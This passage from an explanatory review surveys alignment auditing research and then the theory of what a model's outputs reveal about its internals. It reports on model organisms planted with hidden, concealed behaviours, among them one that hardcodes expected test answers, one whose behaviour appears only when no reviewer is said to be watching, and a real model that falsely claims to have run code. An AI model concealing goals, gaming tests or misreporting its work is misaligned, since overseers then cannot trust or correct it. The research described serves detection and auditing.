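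The five internal tools were two kinds of steering, activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and the logit lens. The logit lens applies the network's final step to an earlier activation to see which tokens that activation would make most likely. On document-trained models that had learned concealment by imitation, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the matching conversation-trained models, the rate stayed at about 34%. On KTO models, the tools did worse than chat alone, by 3.5 percentage points after training on documents and 3.8 after training on conversations.

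Averaged over all four groups, the internal tools made almost no difference, largely because one of them, steering towards honesty, succeeded in only 22.3% of runs. The other four averaged about 3 percentage points above chat. The honesty steering may have been poorly implemented, since its vector came from a single pair of contrasting answers.

The best output tools also had an advantage in this comparison, because an auxiliary model varied their prompts. Oracles, autoencoders and the logit lens all read activations from the same 50 general questions, whatever the investigator suspected, though an auxiliary model could have varied those questions too. The results show that reading activations was no substitute for good prompts, but not how well internal tools would do with equally good prompts.

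### Why evidence may not help the investigator

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools' results outside the investigation. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 made ten guesses at the behaviour from a tool's results alone. In another, a model that knew the answer judged whether individual results pointed to the behaviour. Some tools did well on these tests but didn't help the investigator, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

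One cause is that the investigator never tried text completion, a useful tool, in two thirds of the runs where it was available. When it could supply the opening words, it often chose ones that the model would probably have written anyway. The auxiliary model solved both problems by producing many varied prompts from one request.

A tool can also lead the investigator away from a search that would have worked. Steering models towards honesty often produced confessions to faults they didn't have, which the investigator then pursued. Petri, a program that runs test conversations and summarises the worst ones, had a similar effect. Investigators who read its summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those with chat alone. They found deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone, but found concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60. Overall,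 Petri lowered the success rate to 30.9%.

An investigator can have relevant evidence and still not form the right hypothesis. One model wrote programs that passed tests by storing the expected answers instead of solving the problem. A sparse autoencoder identified features for the input and output formats of programming contests. Such a clue is easier to recognise when you already know the answer, and the investigator responded with general questions about puzzles and code.

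In other cases the investigator used a clue well. With chat alone, it found one document-trained model's opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. It succeeded in 8 runs with sparse autoencoders, 14 with activation oracles, and 15 with either supplied openings or text completion, both of which used an auxiliary model. No internal tool helped with the model that praised Anthropic researchers, but simulated user turns did. The model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator then compared its answers to people from different companies.

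These success rates depend on the investigator as well as the tool, and the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, was a small model even in 2025. A stronger investigator might make better use of the autoencoder's features. It might also write varied prompts without help, which would reduce the advantage of the auxiliary model. The 35.5% success rate for chat is therefore not a limit on what chat can reveal.

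### Three kinds of secret

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) ran a simpler test. The auditor was a small language model that didn't investigate on its own. It was given one exchange with the secret-keeping model and the results from one tool, and was told what kind of secret to look for.

| Secret | Auditor's task | Best method when asking directly |
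|---|---|---|
| A word, such as "gold", that the model gives hints about | Name it in one guess | Supplied openings, though every method did poorly |
| An instruction in the prompt, written in the Base64 code | Describe it in five guesses | Supplied openings, with over 90% success |
| The user's gender | Choose male or female | Supplied openings, with over 90% success |

The supplied openings could begin either the assistant's answer or the user's next message. They worked much better here than in AuditBench, probably because the auditor knew what it was looking for and the openings could be written to draw it out. Sheshadri and colleagues had also trained the AuditBench models against some attacks that used supplied openings. Asking for the secret word in another language improved the results, since training had mainly suppressed the English word.

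Internal tools helped the auditor less on direct questions about the model's secret than on ordinary requests. A model can refuse to name its secret without computing what it is, so its activations may contain little trace of it. Ordinary requests require the model to use the secret, and on these the logit lens and sparse autoencoders usually helped the auditor more than the model's answer alone. Applying the same tools to the model before it learned the secret gave almost no benefit, which is good evidence that they had detected something the training added.

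### When internal tools add something

Internal tools did better in an earlier contest at Anthropic. Four human teams investigated a model with a hidden motive, to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers during training, and three of them found it. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) later gave the task to AI investigators and found that interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to success. Anthropic has since repeated the test with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose motive led to dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. Investigators with descriptions from a natural language autoencoder found the motive more often than those with the comparison tools, even without access to the training data. Investigators could discover the chocolate habit by chatting with the model, but finding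 what connected it to the other habits was harder.

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly when internal tools add to what a model's outputs reveal. The study trained 720 small Gemma models to make yes-or-no decisions. Each case listed ten facts, and the planted rule used between one and four of them. A third of the models also learned to explain the rule truthfully, a third learned no explanation, and a third learned to cite irrelevant facts. An investigator saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others.

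When the model's explanations were true, asking for them worked at least as well as any internal tool. When they were false or missing, tools based on gradients improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. These tools estimate how much a small change to each part of the input would change the answer. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and a circuit-tracing method did not reliably help, because their readings mostly reflected which facts were in the prompt rather than which ones decided the answer.

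Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on how much a tool can help:

gain in best possible accuracy ≤ √(I / 2)

Here I is the information that the tool adds about a decision, beyond the outputs and explanation already available. A gain of 5 percentage points requires I to be at least 2 × 0.05², or 0.005 nats, compared with 0.69 nats in an even yes-or-no decision. If I is zero, the tool can't help an ideal investigator, but it might still help a real one by drawing attention to something the outputs already revealed. A higher success rate with an internal tool therefore doesn't prove that the information was missing from the outputs.

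### How planting changes the ranking

The AuditBench results varied with how the researchers had planted and concealed a behaviour. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Model Organism Lottery* by planting three harmless habits, such as a preference for Italian food, in seven ways. They used two base models with about a billion parameters each and adjusted the training so that a habit appeared about equally often however it was planted. Internal tools still found a habit much more easily when it was planted in some ways than in others. The training method that made a habit easiest to find depended on the habit, the tool and sometimes the base model.

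In one version meant to be more realistic, Szablewski and colleagues worked the habit into the data for a stage of the base model's original training, instead of adding it afterwards. The resulting models were usually among the hardest to read with activation oracles and steering. Models that had picked up a habit by imitating another model's answers were also hard to read. Oracles identified the habit 16.3% of the time in these models, compared with 41.1% in models trained directly. The imitating models learned from text in another model's ordinary style, which may have left fewer obvious traces than specially written training data.

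Narrow training can make internal tools look better than they are. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained two of their three kinds of model without unrelated conversations, and internal tools were unrealistically good at finding the secret word. They then added ten unrelated examples for each one about the secret. But adding unrelated data may not always fix the problem. When Szablewski and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of it, oracles did worse in two of eight comparisons, better in two and about the same in four.

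Planting a behaviour can also damage a model in ways that make a tool look worse. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that 80 of the *Pando* models had lost about 14% of their base model's score for chat quality. They retrained the models with a gentler method, and the logit lens improved most on those that recovered the most general ability. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the damage may partly explain the logit lens's poor results in *Pando*.

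### Behaviours that no one planted

A planted behaviour is usually a recent addition to a finished model, while a natural one may have developed throughout training. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, provide some evidence that this matters. They trained a small set of extra weights on hundreds of models with known behaviours, so that adding the weights to another model would make it describe its own. Investigators with this tool succeeded in 59% of AuditBench runs, against 53% for the next-best tool. (Sheshadri and colleagues later corrected a fault in the KTO models and reran their experiments, so the 59% isn't directly comparable with their 58.0%.)

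Shenoy and colleagues then tested two behaviours that were either new to the model or already present when they trained the extra weights. The model described the behaviours in 22% and 26% of its answers when they were new, but in only 8% and 10% when they were already present. Success on recently planted behaviours may therefore overstate how well the tool would find natural ones.

In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) tested a method on both kinds. The method trains a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour but updates only a small share of its weights. A model that already has the behaviour in some contexts should need fewer changes to learn to show it more widely.

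Researchers first planted five behaviours that appeared only when the system prompt indicated that no one would review the answers. Without that prompt, ten output tests, including some that supplied the opening of the answer, couldn't distinguish these models from matching models without the behaviours. After training 5% of the weights on 450 examples, the planted models showed the behaviour more strongly than their matches in all five pairs. An output test that included the right system prompt could also have exposed the behaviours, but an investigator wouldn't know to use it.

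Kane and colleagues also tested a behaviour that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. An earlier search had found prompts that led to such claims, but none that made the model lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. Kane and colleagues trained the model on each of the three behaviours, updating only 5% of the weights in a small add-on to the network. False claims about running code reached 64% of the level produced by updating the whole add-on, while the other two behaviours stayed at zero. The method can check for a suspected behaviour, but someone still has to think of the behaviour and write examples of it. The AuditBench investigator had to work out the behaviour without being told what to look for.

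## What outputs determine about internal structure

All the output-based tests so far use a limited number of outputs. A researcher who had a language model's exact next-token probabilities after every possible text would know everything about what the model writes and how often. But many different networks could produce those probabilities, so the researcher could infer only a few facts about the network's internal structure from them.

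### How the last layer limits the logits

To get its logits, a language model multiplies its final activation, h, by a fixed matrix with one row of weights for each token. If w_i is the row for token i, then

logit of token i = w_i · h

Take a toy network where h has two numbers and the vocabulary has five tokens. Three prompts might give these logits:

| Token | w | h = (2, 1) | h = (−1, 2) | h = (1, 3) |
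|---|---|---|---|---|
| is | (1, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| are | (−1, 1) | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| was | (1, −1) | 1 | −3 | −2 |
| were | (−1, −1) | −3 | −1 | −4 |
| the | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third activation is the sum of the other two, so its logits are the sum of theirs. Every column of logits this network can produce, for any prompt, is a weighted sum of the first two. The rank of a table is the smallest number of columns whose weighted sums give all the others. Here it can't exceed two, the width of h.

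The limit, which researchers call the softmax bottleneck, also restricts what the model can write. "Is" and "were" always have opposite logits, so one of the two logits is at least 0, and no prompt can make "the" the single most probable token.

In a current model, h may have several thousand numbers and the vocabulary 100,000 tokens. An outsider with access to the logits can collect them for many prompts and estimate the width of the last layer from their rank. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) mentions that Carlini and colleagues used queries in 2024 to extract both the width and the final matrix of commercial models. But the logits don't determine even this matrix uniquely, since doubling every w and halving every h would leave them unchanged.

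### Histories and futures

Golowich and colleagues tested whether something similar holds for longer continuations. They built an "extended logit matrix" with a row for each history and a column for each pair of a future and a next token. The entry for history h, future f and token z is the logit of z after h followed by f, minus the average logit over the vocabulary. Two histories with identical rows would share a Myhill-Nerode state, at least with respect to the futures in the matrix.

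The softmax bottleneck doesn't guarantee a low rank here. In a network of width one, each text sets a single number, which multiplies a fixed list of weights. The network could set that number differently for every combination of history and future. With 1,000 histories and 1,000 futures, it could be 1 when the history and future have the same index and 0 otherwise. The matrix of these numbers, with a row for each history and a column for each future, would then be the identity matrix, which has rank 1,000.

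To measure the rank, Golowich and colleagues took about 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures from Wikipedia and used the 50 most likely tokens for each future. They calculated the matrix's singular values, which measure how much each additional unit of rank contributes. The i-th value was roughly proportional to i^(−α), with α at 0.536 for OLMo 7B and usually a little above 0.5 for the other trained models, from the OLMo, Llama, Mamba and Gemma families. For an untrained OLMo 1B, α was 0.374.

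The threshold is 0.5 because the squared contributions, i^(−2α), have a finite sum only when α is above 0.5. In that case, a fixed rank can reach a given relative accuracy however many histories and futures the matrix covers. When α is below 0.5, the required rank grows with the size of the matrix.

The models clear this threshold only narrowly, and the fitted α tended to fall slightly as the matrices grew, so the claim about all possible histories is an extrapolation. The approximation also improves slowly as its rank d increases. In a test of OLMo 2 1B, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* finds that the average error falls roughly as d^(−0.1), so halving the error would take about a thousand times the rank.

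Even so, the structure is strong enough to generate text. Golowich and colleagues wrote the row for a target text as a weighted sum of the rows for other histories. They then ran OLMo 1B on those histories, added up the logits with the same weights and sampled from the result. This worked even when the other histories were nonsense made by shuffling tokens. When one target text introduced a radio station in Oklahoma, a continuation mentioned broadcasts to Tulsa. The procedure matched the model's own probabilities better than the model did when given only the last five tokens. Finding the weights did require running the model on the target text, though only with nonsense after it.

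They also proved that a model with an exact rank of d is equivalent to a much simpler one, which keeps a list of d numbers, multiplies it by a matrix for each new token and calculates the next-token probabilities from the result. An algorithm that can get the logits after any prompt it chooses can build a close copy of the model in a practical amount of time. Samples alone aren't enough, because even a model of rank 2 can contain a rule that researchers believe no efficient method could learn from samples. The later paper extends the guarantee to models of approximately low rank, but only if the error falls much faster than d^(−0.1). In a demonstration on a small story-writing model, a copy of rank 4,000 produced readable sentences with some odd wording, such as a bear who "soundly looked down the newspaper".

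Such a copy describes the function the network computes, meaning the probabilities it assigns after each text. Its d numbers aren't the network's activations. Multiplying them by any invertible matrix, and adjusting the rest of the copy to compensate, would give another copy with the same outputs. The same kind of low rank appears in transformers and in Mamba, which has a different design. Golowich and colleagues leave open whether anyone could extract concepts from this description of the function.

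### The argument from equivalent networks

The general case against inferring representations from outputs is short:

1. Networks with different internal representations can compute the same function.
2. Outputs, however many there are, show only which function a network computes.
3. So outputs alone don't determine a network's internal representations.

It takes only two hidden units to see how different networks can compute the same function. Let p be the number of positive words in a review and n the number of negative ones. Each of these networks calculates p − n:

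| Network | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Output | p = 5, n = 2 | p = 2, n = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | p | n | unit 1 − unit 2 | 5 − 2 = 3 | 2 − 5 = −3 |
| B | p + n | n | unit 1 − 2 × unit 2 | 7 − 4 = 3 | 7 − 10 = −3 |
| C | p − n | p + n | unit 1 | 3 | −3 |

Network A has one unit for praise and one for criticism. Network B has a unit that responds equally to both. Network C calculates the balance of praise and criticism in its first unit, and its output doesn't depend on its second. All three give the same output for any review, so their outputs can't distinguish them.

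*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) lists similar rewrites that leave the outputs unchanged in networks of ReLU units, a common type that outputs zero instead of any negative value. A researcher can renumber the units, double a unit's incoming weights and halve its outgoing ones, split a unit into two copies and divide its outgoing weights between them, or add a unit with no outgoing weight. *Exploring the Complexity of Deep Neural Networks through Functional Equivalence* (2023) notes that even networks with different architectures can compute the same function.

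Renumbering a network's units hardly counts as a new representation, but much larger internal changes can also leave its labels the same. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits. They then altered its hidden activations for 1,024 of the digits until a plot of them looked like two elephants. The network still gave every training image the same label as before.

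*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) constructs two small, noisy networks whose output probabilities match exactly. In one, the input reaches the output through every other unit, and in the other it follows a single path. Recording only inputs and outputs could not distinguish the networks, however many trials were run. Recording one internal unit as well distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

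Outputs rule out some accounts of how a model works internally. If a model's predictions after "The key" and "The keys" differ, its final activations must differ too. Outputs can also be evidence against the idea that the model is a look-up table, a stored list of inputs and their outputs. Yetman (2025) points out in *Representation in large language models* that such a table could in principle reproduce any finite function. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ texts of 20 tokens, far too many for any network to store.

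A table of remembered training examples would fail on new inputs. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained an Othello model on data that left out a quarter of the possible games, and it still chose legal moves 99.98% of the time when tested on the full range of games. According to Yetman, this result makes a look-up table implausible but does not prove that the model uses representations. Yetman counts an internal state as a representation if it carries information the system can use, using that information enables robust behaviour, and the state helps cause that behaviour. Outputs can show that the behaviour is robust, but not which internal state, if any, meets the other conditions.

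### Two networks that draw the same skull

The argument would matter less in practice if training always led to much the same internal organisation. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where two search methods led to very different internal organisations. Each network takes the position of a pixel and outputs its colour, so running the network on every position draws a picture. Drawing the values of each hidden unit in the same way shows what that unit contributes.

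One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing their favourites from sets of 15. Kumar and colleagues rearranged this network into ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then took a second network with the same layers and random weights, and trained it by gradient descent, the usual method, to reproduce the picture.

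The Picbreeder network and the trained network produce skulls that look the same, but the networks differ internally. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the two sides don't become symmetric until the output. Changing a single weight in the Picbreeder network could open the mouth or make the skull wink, while similar changes to the trained network distorted the picture.

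Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate parts of the network do what one shared part could do, and entangled because features that should be independent affect each other. They hypothesise that conventional training tends to produce such representations, including in large language models.

The trained network might only look disorganized because it stores tidy features as combinations of units. The researchers therefore also tested combinations by moving many weights at once in random directions. Even then, only the Picbreeder skull changed in orderly ways.

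This is good evidence that the two networks differ, but weaker evidence about why. People on Picbreeder chose among randomly altered pictures, which may have favoured networks that still produced recognisable pictures when altered. The Picbreeder network also grew gradually from a small one. The trained network learned a single picture, while a language model is trained on many examples of addition or grammatical agreement and may gain more from a shared procedure. Kumar and colleagues accept that more data or a different architecture could change the result.

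Kumar and colleagues' evidence from language models is only suggestive, because the outputs fit more than one explanation. In three trials of each question, GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but failed with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. They take this as clear evidence that GPT-3 has separate procedures for adding different objects. But a single procedure could produce the same errors if GPT-3 sometimes misread the animal question. GPT-4 answers both questions correctly, and they acknowledge that it might have one procedure or just several that together cover more cases.

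### Whether simplicity picks out one account

One could argue that researchers should prefer the simplest network that computes the function, as scientists prefer simple theories. One measure of simplicity is the sum of the squared weights, which is 4 for network A, 8 for B and 5 for C. The lowest possible sum for this function is 2√2, or about 2.8, and a network reaches it only if its hidden layer carries nothing but the difference p − n.

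Requiring the smallest weights determines much of the internal structure of a linear network with one hidden layer. Braun and colleagues proved that all the solutions with the smallest weights have the same pattern of similarities between inputs, so their hidden activations can differ only by a rotation or reflection. Training can also lead to such solutions. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) shows that two linear networks trained on the same data from small random weights end up with identical similarity patterns.

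But there is more than one way to measure simplicity. Minimising the size of the activations and outgoing weights, instead of all the weights, also gives a unique similarity pattern, but usually a different one. The network under study may also not be the simplest. If it is A, the rule gives the wrong answer, because A has separate units for praise and criticism.

Practical demands could also favour some solutions over others. Braun and colleagues found that a network must use representations suited to its task to tolerate random noise in its weights as well as possible. Tolerating noise in the inputs doesn't require such representations, and neither does accuracy on new data. A network that does well on new data could therefore still have an arbitrary internal organisation, at least if it is linear, as the proofs assume. Tests on the digit network gave similar results.

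### Changing the network or giving it a new task

Changing equivalent networks can make their outputs differ. Adding 1 to the second unit lowers the output by 1 in network A, by 2 in B and not at all in C. The weight changes to the skull networks worked the same way. Unusual inputs, such as the taxi detours described earlier, can distinguish two networks that agree only on ordinary inputs, but not networks that agree on every input.

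New tasks offer another test, because networks with the same outputs may learn differently. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, use this in a method they call an inductive-bias probe. Inductive bias means the way a learner tends to generalise from limited data. For Othello, the method works as follows:

1. Give every possible board a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Train a copy of the model further on a small set of games labelled by their boards.
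3. Have the copy label other games.
4. Repeat with fresh copies and new random labels.

If the model generalises by board, two games that lead to the same board should get the same label each time, while games that lead to different boards should often get different ones. Vafa and colleagues score each property from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect).

A transformer trained on 20 million Othello games scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer with no earlier training scored 0.71 and 0.84 on the same measures, so learning to predict moves hadn't made the model more inclined to generalise by board. Still, about 90% of the moves the trained models rated most likely were legal. Vafa and colleagues found that the models tended to group together boards with the same legal next moves, a distinction needed to predict the next move. When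 they trained a model to output the whole board, it often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with the correct set of legal moves.

Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict planets' positions in simulated solar systems, and its predictions were nearly perfect (R² above 0.9999). They then trained it to predict the strength of the gravitational force on each planet, and used a program to find a formula that fitted its answers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was close to Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't involve distance. The program did find the correct law every time from the answers of a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and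 velocities.

The comparison model had an advantage, because a planet's own mass hardly affects its path around a much heavier sun. A model could therefore predict orbits very well without learning that mass, which it would need to calculate the force. This doesn't explain why the formulas also get the effect of distance wrong. But a program that fits formulas to inaccurate predictions may return a different odd formula each time, so the five formulas are better evidence that the model lacked Newton's law than that it had learned five other laws.

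An inductive-bias probe measures what a model learns easily, which may differ from what its activations contain. For example, Kenneth Li's group edited the board encoded in an Othello model's activations and showed that the model used it to choose moves. The model might still not use that board when learning a new task from a few examples.

### When internal evidence leaves several explanations

Access to the activations removes only some of this uncertainty. A linear probe could read p, n, their sum or their difference perfectly from any of networks A, B and C, so the probe's success doesn't show which of these quantities the network uses. Vafa and colleagues raise the same problem for Othello, where a representation of the board can label each disk by its color or by whether it belongs to the player whose turn it is. Both labelings describe the same position, but earlier researchers got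 different results when they probed for them.

Comparing two networks' activations can also mislead. Braun and colleagues used linear regression to predict one network's hidden activations from another's. The accuracy of the predictions depended mainly on the kind of solution each network had found, and much less on whether the two computed the same function.

Recording only some of a network's units can also leave its internal structure ambiguous. He et al. describe a five-unit network in which only three units are recorded. The recordings depend on the other two only through the product of their reliabilities, so reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.4 would give the same data as 0.64 and 0.5. Setting one of the unrecorded units by hand removes the ambiguity.

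They also derived how many experiments it takes to establish a claim about a network's mechanism. If α is the acceptable chance of wrongly asserting the claim, the average number needed is at least

ln(1/α) / D

where D is the information per experiment that separates the real network from the closest one for which the claim is false. At α = 0.05 and D = 0.01, that is about 300 experiments. For the pair of networks with matching outputs, D is zero if the researcher records only outputs, so no number is enough.

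He and colleagues applied this to claims about which attention heads, the units that carry out attention, hold the answer to a task. They replaced some heads' activations with those from another prompt and checked whether the output followed that prompt. GPT-2 small needed three heads for one task, while five models with the same architecture needed only two each, although all six were at least 98.9% accurate. In seven assistants with up to 7.6 billion parameters, the method established 220 of 223 claims. A typical claim was that some set of at most a given number of heads carries the answer. Several sets can satisfy such a claim, and it doesn't specify how the heads compute the answer.
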